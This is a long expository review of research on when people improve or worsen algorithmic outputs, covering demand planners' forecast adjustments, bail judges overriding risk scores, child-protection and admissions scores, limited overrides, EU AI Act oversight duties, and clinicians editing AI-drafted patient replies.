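If planners regularly raise forecasts by too much, a company can use its records to correct for this. In the working paper, Fildes and colleagues fitted a formula to each company's past data:

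corrected forecast = *a* × software's forecast + *b* × planner's adjustment

The weights *a* and *b* are those that would have best predicted past sales, with separate pairs for upward and downward adjustments. If *b* is 0.4, for example, the formula treats an adjustment of 100 units as 40. This kind of statistical correction, called *debiasing*, keeps the planner's information but changes how much it counts.

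Fildes and colleagues estimated the weights from about the first 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. They also tried a simpler rule that halves every adjustment, adapted from Blattberg and Hoch's 1990 proposal to give the model and the manager equal weight. The table shows average percentage errors in the test data.

| Adjustments | Software alone | Planner's forecast | Adjustment halved | Debiased |
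|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Halving the adjustments helped when they were upward but lost much of the benefit when they were downward. Debiasing improved on the planners' forecasts in all four rows, but for the manufacturers' upward adjustments it only brought the average error back to about the level of the software's forecasts. Fildes and colleagues also warn that planners who know a formula will correct their figures may put in less effort, or exaggerate their adjustments to get the result they want.

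In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) later reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones, particularly large ones, typically helped. Debiasing worked here too. Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a range from 16.5% to 84.4%, apparently for the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate.

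The reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners used private information effectively. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. In a conference talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024), Fildes and Goodwin say that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment.

### An experiment that measured profit

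A company can check whether an adjustment made a forecast more accurate without running an experiment, by comparing both the software's forecast and the planner's with actual sales. The effect on profit is harder to check, because a shop stocks its shelves according to one forecast and nobody sees what it would have earned with the other.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele ran a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. It covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, who did the job of demand planners. An algorithm made the stocking decisions, using a demand forecast as one of its inputs. It used the software's forecast unchanged for one group of products, while merchants could change the forecast first for the other. The two groups were similar in profit margins, existing stock and supplier size. Letting merchants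 change the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average.

The merchants appear to have known something useful. Edits add error of their own, so they help on average only if they offset more of the software's error than they add. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix to the article reports both effects on the variance of the errors, a measure of how widely they spread. The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance through their size alone but removed 4,130 by offsetting the software's errors, a net reduction of about 1,770. Very little of the improvement came from moving all the forecasts up or down together, so the merchants must have had some idea of which ones were wrong.

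Most of the extra profit came from a few products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by their gross margin in the previous year. The top 10%, which had brought in 62% of the total margin, accounted for about two-thirds of the gain from human changes. The top 30% accounted for 107% of the gain, because changes to the remaining products lost money overall. Merchants had more reason to take care over high-earning parts, and a company could keep nearly all the benefit by asking them to review only those.

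Merchants' changes also improved forecasts for new products, cutting the average squared error by about 61% for those in the growth stage of their life cycle, though there were only 521 of these. For established products, the error hardly changed. New parts have little sales history for software to work from, and merchants may have other sources of information. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article about earlier research by Kesavan and Kushwaha, explains that dealerships handle most repairs while a car is under warranty and buy the parts from the original manufacturers. Those manufacturers therefore see demand for a part before independent shops do, and the shops' buyers often talk to the manufacturers.

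### Why profit and accuracy can differ

Merchants' changes also raised profit on parts from large suppliers, although their effect on accuracy there was small enough to be chance. One reason this can happen is that forecasting too low can cost a shop more than forecasting too high. Car owners need their cars and will go elsewhere if a part is out of stock, so a missed sale is usually lost for good. Suppose a shop could sell 10 units of a part, the software forecasts 8, and a merchant raises the forecast to 13. The error grows from 2 to 3. If the shop stocks the forecast amount, earns $40 on each sale and loses $5 on each unsold part, the software's forecast costs it $80 in missed sales, while the merchant's costs it $15 in leftover stock, so the shop is $65 better off with the less accurate forecast.

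Accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to which edits are worth making. In a late-2025 issue of the forecasting journal Foresight, Johann Robette and Alexandre Warembourg propose sorting products by whether a better forecast would affect the business, and concentrating on those where it would. None of this means that planners should always forecast high. A well-designed stocking algorithm already allows for the cost of running out, so a planner who raises the forecast for the same reason counts that cost twice.

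The divergence also helps reconcile the experiment with the reanalysis. Counting the share of products that improved gives a product that hardly sells the same weight as one that earns a large share of the profit. Planners who help with only half of their products could still be worth their wages if that half includes the products that earn the most profit.

### An experiment with the opposite result

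Kesavan and Kushwaha's earlier experiment, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), found that human intervention reduced profit by 5.77%. A car-parts retailer had a tool that flagged poorly selling products for removal from its shops, and buyers rejected more than half of its choices, usually to keep a product on the shelf. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some shops and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The buyers' decisions raised profit on growth-stage products by more than 23% but lost money on mature and declining products, which make up most car parts.

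The two experiments agree about new products. Their overall results differ, possibly because buyers in the earlier experiment overrode the final decision, while merchants in the later one edited an input and the algorithm still made the decision. If a merchant is slightly too optimistic about an old part, the edit may change the stock only a little or not at all, whereas a buyer who overrides the tool keeps the part on the shelf. No experiment has compared the two arrangements directly, and the products and tools may have differed in other ways.

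Researchers also disagree about whether people help more when demand is hard to predict. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* (Choi, Forker and colleagues, FM magazine) reports that managers at a car-parts retailer improved stocking decisions when demand was volatile. But *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023), a field experiment in retail, found that people added most to AI forecasts when uncertainty was low and the forecast looked far ahead, and least when uncertainty was high and the forecast was short-term. Volatile demand gives planners more errors to correct, but they benefit from this only if they know what is causing the volatility.

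### Why planners make needless edits

Some edits have little to do with accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin compare the smallest ones to a calling card that shows the planner is still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the early forecasts, then tire and accept the later ones. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviews other motives. Planners may adjust forecasts to appear competent, to keep up their skills in case the software fails, or to satisfy colleagues who like a smooth graph. Departments may also push forecasts up or down to suit their own plans.

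Planners can also persuade themselves they know more than they do. Sales rise and fall partly at random, but people can find an explanation for almost any movement. Fildes and Goodwin describe planners who studied the latest changes in a sales graph and ignored earlier years. Some companies gave their software only the last six months of data, so it had little chance of finding a seasonal pattern, and planners had to correct its poor forecasts.

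Outside pressure can reverse the usual advantage of downward changes. At the retailer that Choi and colleagues studied, some shops belonged to the company and others to independent owners. Managers reported that the independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the software as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the software, they reduced stock 7% of the time for company shops and 37% of the time for independent shops, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold. Downward adjustments do well when the pressure is to be optimistic, but a cut may be no better informed than an increase when someone wants a lower figure.

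### Recording reasons and checking results

If planners have to give a reason for each edit, they may drop the edits they can't justify. Recording the reasons also lets the company find out later which were good. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Three had software with a space for notes, but planners used it so erratically that they couldn't explain their own past adjustments from the notes. Fildes and colleagues suggest having planners choose a reason from a standard list. A company could then look up how much past promotions had raised sales before adjusting for the next one.

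Reasons for edits are more useful when the company also checks the results. *Forecast value added* is how much each step in the process improves accuracy over the step before. Doherty (2024), who is critical of the method, says it is meant to cut waste by measuring what each person's input contributes. If the software's forecast was 20 units off and the planner's was 14 off, the planner reduced the error by 6 units. A company that tracks this by planner, product and reason can see which edits to encourage. In *Against Your Better Judgment?*, their article on the survey and the four companies, Fildes and Goodwin conclude that many organisations would forecast better if they limited adjustments, required written justifications and assessed the results.

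Records and feedback don't guarantee better edits. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, cited in the working paper, people kept making harmful adjustments even while a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. In two experiments reported in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters saw the average effect of past promotions along with other information about the next one. The other information distracted them from the average, and they misinterpreted it. A company may therefore need to correct predictable biases statistically as well as tell planners about them.

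### Language-model agents as planners

Researchers have also begun to give the planner's job to AI agents. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the travel company Trip.com. A general-purpose forecasting model, TimesFM, produces the first forecast. A language-model agent then looks up holidays, past sales and notes on its earlier mistakes, and revises the forecast through a small set of permitted operations, such as multiplying the values for a range of dates by a fixed factor or replacing those for particular days. It can't change past sales or overwrite the original forecast. The agent is instructed to give evidence and a confidence rating for every edit, and the system keeps a log, which provides the kind of record the British companies lacked.

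Liao and colleagues tested the system on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. Sales on the route fall sharply during the Spring Festival holiday, but TimesFM predicted roughly normal sales for the 2026 holiday and was off by 263% on average. The agent replaced TimesFM's forecasts with sales from the matching days of the previous year's festival, which reduced the error to 33%. Prophet, an established forecasting program that had the holiday dates, was off by 156%.

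A longer test covered 126 days and four holidays. The agent beat Prophet on every holiday, but its average error in tickets over the whole period was about the same as Prophet's. The reported figures imply that on ordinary days the agent was off by about 205 (in rescaled units), compared with 204 for the unedited TimesFM forecast and 153 for Prophet. The agent thus left the forecast largely alone when it had no special event to correct for, as Fildes and Goodwin advise human planners to do, but this meant it kept TimesFM's errors on ordinary days.

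These tests cover a single route and include no human planners. A fixed rule that copied last year's holiday sales might have done nearly as well. Holiday dates are also public, but a planner's most valuable information may come from a phone call with a supplier, and an agent can use that only if somebody passes it on. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people passed on such information as written guidance to a language model that manages stock. Some told it that blazers sell poorly in summer, and others that orders in transit might never arrive.

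## Judges and caseworkers who may override a risk score

Like demand planners, judges and caseworkers often know things that the software doesn't, so they may have good reasons to override it. But planners find out within weeks, from the sales figures, whether an adjustment was right. Judges and caseworkers never see what would have happened if they had decided the other way, so it is hard for anyone to tell their good overrides from their bad ones.

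### From a score to a recommendation

A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, and someone must choose a cut-off to turn it into a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city on the US East Coast where a tool gives arrested people points for facts such as their age, past convictions and probation status. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of arrest for a new crime. The tool recommends detention for anyone with a new-crime score of 6, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

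Judges see the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contains facts the tool doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charge and whether the person is homeless. They usually decide from this report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. They can override the tool for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

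A judge may override the tool because they disagree with its cut-off or because they think it ranks defendants wrongly. A judge who thinks the city jails too many people will release some defendants whom the tool recommends detaining, even if they accept its ranking of who is riskiest. Only a judge who disputes the ranking is claiming to predict misconduct better than the tool does.

Recommendations also influence judges independently of the scores behind them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that this happened even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of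 a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who followed the tool is harder to blame if something goes wrong. Some judges followed the recommendations more closely than others, and Albright found that this widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

Elections also seem to affect how judges respond to risk scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

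### Estimating what the tool would have achieved

Angelova and colleagues test whether judges rank defendants better than the tool by comparing the two at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 with the lowest scores would have led to only 11 such cases, the judge's departures from the ranking led to three extra cases of misconduct. Because the number released is the same, a judge gets neither credit nor blame for being stricter or more lenient than the tool.

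The judge jailed some of those 80 low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues use the court's shift system, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random. Judges working similar shifts therefore see similar defendants, but some release far more of them than others. If a lenient judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those people is close to the average for all such defendants, including those whom stricter judges would have jailed. Where no judge is lenient enough, the researchers plot the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, and extend the line to 100% release. They repeat this for a range of cut-off scores to estimate how the tool would have done at each judge's release rate.

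The estimates depend on the line continuing in the same direction beyond the data. It only has to be extended a short way, because many judges already release most low-scoring defendants. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and beyond that point assumed the outcome most favourable to the judges, their main result barely changed.

With this method, Angelova and colleagues test only a risk score's ranking of defendants, not its cut-off. The question is therefore different from the one in the Dane County trial, where the score tended to recommend cash bail too often, possibly because of a fault in its cut-off.

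### How many judges beat the tool

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. The 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same shares. About 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

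The margin of error on the 10% runs from almost none of the judges to about a fifth of them, and the margin on the 69% is wider. The tool is also a fairly weak benchmark, because it is a simple points system. When the researchers compared the judges with a more sophisticated model that used the same facts, the share who did better fell to 5%.

Differences between judges seem to reflect skill as well as luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose estimated misconduct rate was 1 point higher than the tool's in the earlier half were, on average, 0.69 points higher in the later half.

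Other goals don't seem to explain why judges do badly on this measure. The law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. They might accept more missed court dates to prevent violent crime, but when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The less accurate judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since judges who beat the tool on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release.

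### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues called judges "high-skill" if their estimated chance of doing worse than the tool was below 90%. This definition is generous, since a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would qualify. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, while the remaining judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others. Experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree did not predict skill. Police work was the only background that did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. The two groups treated the facts behind the score in much the same way, so they probably differed in how they used information that the tool lacked.

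Less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither predicts risk well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed warning signs that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to others. They set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, although the reports didn't show what defendants could afford. More skilled judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Some of their advantage may therefore come from using their discretion well to set conditions that prevented misconduct, rather than from predicting who is dangerous.

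Less skilled judges also reacted more strongly after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case has almost no bearing on the next defendant, but these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave less weight to demographic facts such as race and more to mental health, addiction and money. These comparisons involve few judges and don't prove that any one habit caused the better results.

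### A risk score for child-protection teams

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a field experiment in child protection. It took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. The teams investigate about 30% of reports. For randomly chosen households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted the chance the child would enter foster care within two years. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

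The score summarised the family's past contact with the authorities, and workers could already look up nearly all of that history. It did not reflect the new allegation and came with no recommendation. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The investigators who later visited families did not routinely see it.

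Children in households with the score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is significant (p = 0.046), but the researchers had registered only the six measures in advance, not how they would combine them. Repeat reports and removals into foster care did not detectably change.

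Teams with the score chose different children to investigate, though they did not investigate more families or more of the children with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also later had fewer worrying hospital visits, which suggests that these teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

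Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' discussion notes. When the score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed.

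The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers chose the word lists themselves, and a program that sorted the notes by topic barely distinguished teams that had seen a score from those that hadn't. The researchers also can't rule out that a score of any value would have reminded teams to think about family history.

### Why the bail and child-protection results differ

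Grimon and Mills measured the effect of giving people a score, while Angelova and colleagues measured the effect of letting people depart from one. Both results could hold in the same office, because a score might improve officials' decisions even if following its ranking strictly would improve them further.

Grimon and Mills could not legally let the score decide alone, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favour the score, they find that teams using it did slightly better than the score would have done alone. That difference could easily be chance, so the evidence that teams improved on the score is weaker than the evidence that the score helped them. The estimates also suggest that the score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, without a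 matching reduction in harm.

The social workers also had better private information than the judges. They knew the new allegation, which is often the most important fact in the case and sometimes settles it by law. For example, a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history. The judges' extra information was mostly a few lines in a report. The judges also decided alone, while the social workers had to agree as a team.

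Caseworkers can sometimes spot a faulty score. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), looked at a child-welfare hotline where the software sometimes displayed the wrong score. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

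### Advisers who know more than the records

By talking to students, college advisers also get information that software lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* examines a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where 520 first-year students had specially trained advisers and an early-warning system that flagged academic risk. After six years, these students' graduation rate was 7% higher than that of 517 students with ordinary advising. Ten other institutions ran the same programme without significant gains, so the software alone is unlikely to explain the result.

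The study tests whether advisers used knowledge from outside the records. It compares students who look alike in the university's data and asks whether an adviser's choice of action, such as sending a student to see an instructor, is still linked to later grades or to staying enrolled. If so, either the action made a difference or the adviser knew something the records lacked. Of the 20 kinds of action that advisers could log, five showed such a link. On this basis, the study estimates that outside knowledge plausibly guided two in three of the advisers' interventions.

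The word "plausibly" is needed because the study includes a proof that records of this kind can never settle the matter, since advisers with real expertise and advisers without it can produce exactly the same data. A link between an adviser's action and poor grades could mean that the action did harm, or that the adviser was helping students whose problems the records didn't show. The advisers' notes offer some support for the more favourable reading. One adviser learned that a student could not walk far and arranged a timetable with classrooms close together. However, the researchers did not have the software's past risk ratings, so they could not see when advisers had departed from them.

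### Admissions officers and arbitrary scores

Lee and colleagues studied a different danger, that a partly arbitrary score may affect a decision. They built two models to predict admission to a selective US university, using the same method but slightly different years of past data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave 73% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

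When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

The result is only partly reassuring, because the data can rule out only effects larger than about 1 percentage point. Just 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a lucky score could still have raised someone's chances by about a quarter. The officers may also have paid little attention to the scores, in which case even a good score could not have helped them decide. The university presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and did not recommend a decision. With bail judges, by contrast, the share of people released fell by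 14 percentage points when the tool's advice switched from release to detention.

### Rationing overrides

Officials can't override every recommendation they disagree with, because housing places run out and managers object. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who follows a default rule, such as giving housing to the neediest household, but can override it a fixed number of times. In this model, the best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving that override for later.

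When overrides are limited, the best time to use one depends on whether the benefits come in similar amounts or mostly from rare emergencies. Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left and one override. The default is right half the time, and when it is wrong, an override brings an average gain of 10. Saving the override for the final decision is worth 5 on average, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain of 5 or more. If every gain is exactly 10, that means using it at the first opportunity. But if nine gains in ten are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 91, the average is still 10, and the caseworker should pass up a gain of 1 now in case the final decision offers a gain of 91. Doubling all the gains would not change these choices, because the value of waiting would double too.

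Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used their own judgement, so the researchers inferred a "default" from the usual pattern of placements and counted departures from it as overrides. When places in transitional housing had recently opened up, caseworkers were less likely to override a default of housing by sending a household to an emergency shelter. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, though staffing could explain that. The records don't show whether the overrides helped anyone.

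Pokharel and colleagues suggest that software should help caseworkers see when to save an override for a later case. An organisation could also set a formal limit on overrides, but the model assumes that caseworkers know how much each override will gain, and most of the bail judges would have been wrong about that. A limit would reduce the damage these judges could do, but it would not improve anyone's choices, and it would also restrict the few judges who improve on the tool.

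### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act lists university admissions and some uses in policing and the courts among its high-risk uses.

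These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

The American bail judges already had the power that Article 14 protects. They could reject any recommendation without permission, and most of them made worse decisions when they did. Warnings about automation bias address the opposite problem, over-reliance, and could encourage more overrides from people whose overrides do harm. A right to override therefore does not ensure good overrides, although the judges who improved on the tool needed that right to do so.

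Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the bail study, neither experience nor a law degree predicted which judges would do well, which suggests that competence is hard to recognise from a CV. Results are a better guide, but Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether overrides improve decisions.

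Even a court that measured how well its judges override the risk score would struggle to decide which judges should keep that power. The judges in the study handled about 600 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues' estimates were still too imprecise to rate most judges individually. They suggest teaching all judges which facts are worth considering, giving them regular feedback on defendants who went on to commit misconduct, and adding to the algorithm the facts that the best judges use.

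## Doctors who edit AI-drafted replies to patients

Unlike a judge with a bail recommendation, a doctor can keep some parts of a drafted message and correct or delete others. Doctors also have a lot of information the AI lacks, because they know how their clinic works and may know the patient. But they often answer messages outside working hours, and errors in a fluent draft are hard to spot.

### From message to reply

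Nearly 90% of US health systems have a portal where patients can see their records and write to their care team (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). Messages from patients rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Office visits rose too, so the messages seem to have added to clinicians' work without replacing much of it.

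Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, has built a drafting tool into its software. When a patient writes, the software sends the message to a language model along with facts from the patient's record, such as age, allergies and the latest clinic note. The clinician sees a draft reply when they open the message, and can send it as it stands, edit it, or write their own instead.

Studies of these tools usually count a draft as "used" if the clinician clicked the button to start from it, even if they then deleted most of it. Usage figures are therefore an upper limit on how much AI text reaches patients.

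### Low use and little time saved

Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 early studies, many of them simulations. In the live trials, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, clinicians ignored most of the drafts. Garcia and colleagues gave drafts to 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. On average, the clinicians used 20% of them. Replies took 12 seconds longer than before, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error allows for an average saving of about 6 seconds at most.

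The Stanford clinicians nevertheless reported less mental load and exhaustion. Only 73 completed the surveys both before and after the trial, and there was no comparison group, so the improvement may be partly due to which clinicians responded. It may also be real, because correcting a draft can feel easier than writing a reply from scratch, even when it takes just as long.

Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) ran a trial at UC San Diego, described in *AI-generated draft replies integrated into health records and physicians' electronic communication*. One group of doctors got drafts immediately, a second got them later, and a third worked without them. Hu and colleagues report that, across 10,679 replies, doctors with drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies, but the time they spent replying did not change. They tended to keep the draft's pleasantries and rewrite its substance. Some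 liked the drafts as starting points, but others found them too nice and too likely to recommend a visit.

In a third trial, by Afshar and colleagues (2024), clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Overall use was 17.5% among the initial 27 doctors and rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that added 17 nurses. After the researchers rewrote the model's instructions, doctors gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but did not use more of them.

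In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that the drafts were little used, almost always needed editing and did not consistently save time.

Clinicians are right to ignore a poor draft, and these trials did not establish how many of the ignored drafts were good. Low use therefore does not show that clinicians rely too little on the drafts.

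### Why drafts can slow replies down

Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. Their use of AI drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the model, and averaged 19.4%. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. However, clinicians chose which drafts to use, and may have used them for easier messages that would have been quicker to answer anyway.

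The software also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that were never sent a reply. Those drafts could not have saved anyone any writing.

Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, describes a newer study with seemingly contradictory results. Turnaround times rose when clinicians adopted a drafting tool, yet using the tool was associated with faster replies. Work outside normal hours did not fall.

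AI drafts can save time whenever a clinician uses them and still make replies slightly slower overall. Suppose that using a draft saves 24 seconds of writing, but the clinician spends 6 seconds looking at the draft before every reply, including those they write themselves. If they use one draft in five, they save an average of 4.8 seconds of writing per reply but spend 6 seconds looking at the draft, so the average reply takes 1.2 seconds longer.

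Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, warns that drafts can slow a hospital network down unless clinicians actively engage with them. But using more drafts might not speed clinicians up, because the ones they now ignore may be the ones that need the most editing. Showing drafts only for messages that are likely to need a reply would reduce the time clinicians spend reading drafts without pushing them to accept worse text.

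Some edits could also become unnecessary if the software had better information. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about interpreting clinical findings took doctors the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because there were so many of them. A clinic could much more easily give the software its appointment rules than a doctor's judgement.

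Reply time also doesn't measure what happens after the message is sent. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, uses AI to draft clinicians' comments on test results. It reports that when clinicians started from the draft, they saved only nine seconds per comment but received 32% fewer follow-up messages about results. These are the hospital system's own figures, and clinicians may again have used the drafts for simpler results. If the reduction is real, a longer and more thorough message could save more time later than it takes to check.

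### Scoring how much a clinician would change

Timing live replies is slow and expensive, and it does not show which parts of a draft cause the work. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth College developed an automatic estimate of editing load. They count what a clinician would have to add and remove to turn an AI draft into the reply that the clinician wrote to the same message without seeing the draft.

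Their program splits the clinician's reply into sentences. For each sentence, a specially trained language model searches the draft for content that the clinician would not need to rewrite. If it finds any, the program counts an *expected match*. If it doesn't, the program counts an *expected addition*. The program then removes the matched text from the draft and counts each remaining sentence as an *expected deletion*. On 50 test cases, the model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time about whether there was a match.

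Three scores follow from these counts:

precision = matches / (matches + deletions)

recall = matches / (matches + additions)

edit-F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Precision is the share of the draft worth keeping, recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers, and edit-F1 combines them into a score from 0 to 1.

A woman who takes a drug for acid reflux might write to her doctor that she constantly feels sick. The doctor would reply in four sentences, while the AI would draft eight.

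| Content | Where it appears | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry you feel sick; please call to book a visit | Both | 2 matches |
| Could you be pregnant? Have you started any new medicines? | Doctor's reply only | 2 additions |
| Six sentences about side effects, meals and drinking water | Draft only | 6 deletions |

Precision is 2/8, or 0.25, and recall is 2/4, or 0.5. The edit-F1 score is 4/12, or about 0.33.

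Seegmiller and colleagues interpret edit-F1 as the expected reduction in editing load, assuming that adding and deleting a sentence take equal effort. In the example, deleting all eight draft sentences and writing four new ones would take 12 changes. Keeping the two matching sentences reduces this to 8, a third fewer, hence the score of 0.33. But the score does not measure the work saved compared with writing from scratch, since a doctor who dislikes a draft can open a blank reply and write only the four sentences. Compared with that, editing the draft saves writing two sentences but requires deleting six, so it reduces work only if deleting a sentence takes less than a third of the effort of writing one, even before counting the time spent reading the draft.

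### What the Dartmouth scores show

Seegmiller and colleagues trained models on nearly all of a set of 146,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians. They tested the models' drafts on three smaller sets. For 300 real messages, four experienced nurses wrote the reply they would send if they had unlimited time. Clinicians did the same for another 100 messages, which a language model had partly invented to protect privacy. The last set had 300 real messages with the replies clinicians had sent.

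The researchers tested three small models that a hospital can run on its own computers, first with basic instructions and then after adapting them with a method called TADPOLE. TADPOLE trains a model on past exchanges, then on pairs of replies, teaching it to prefer the one with more of the content that clinicians value, such as questions about symptoms. The researchers also tested three larger models, but only on the partly invented messages, because they could not send the others to outside companies.

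| Source of the draft | Nurses' ideal replies | Replies to partly invented messages | Replies actually sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, basic instructions | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Small models after TADPOLE | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Best larger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Not tested | 0.26 | Not tested |
| Another clinician's reply | Not tested | 0.24 | Not tested |

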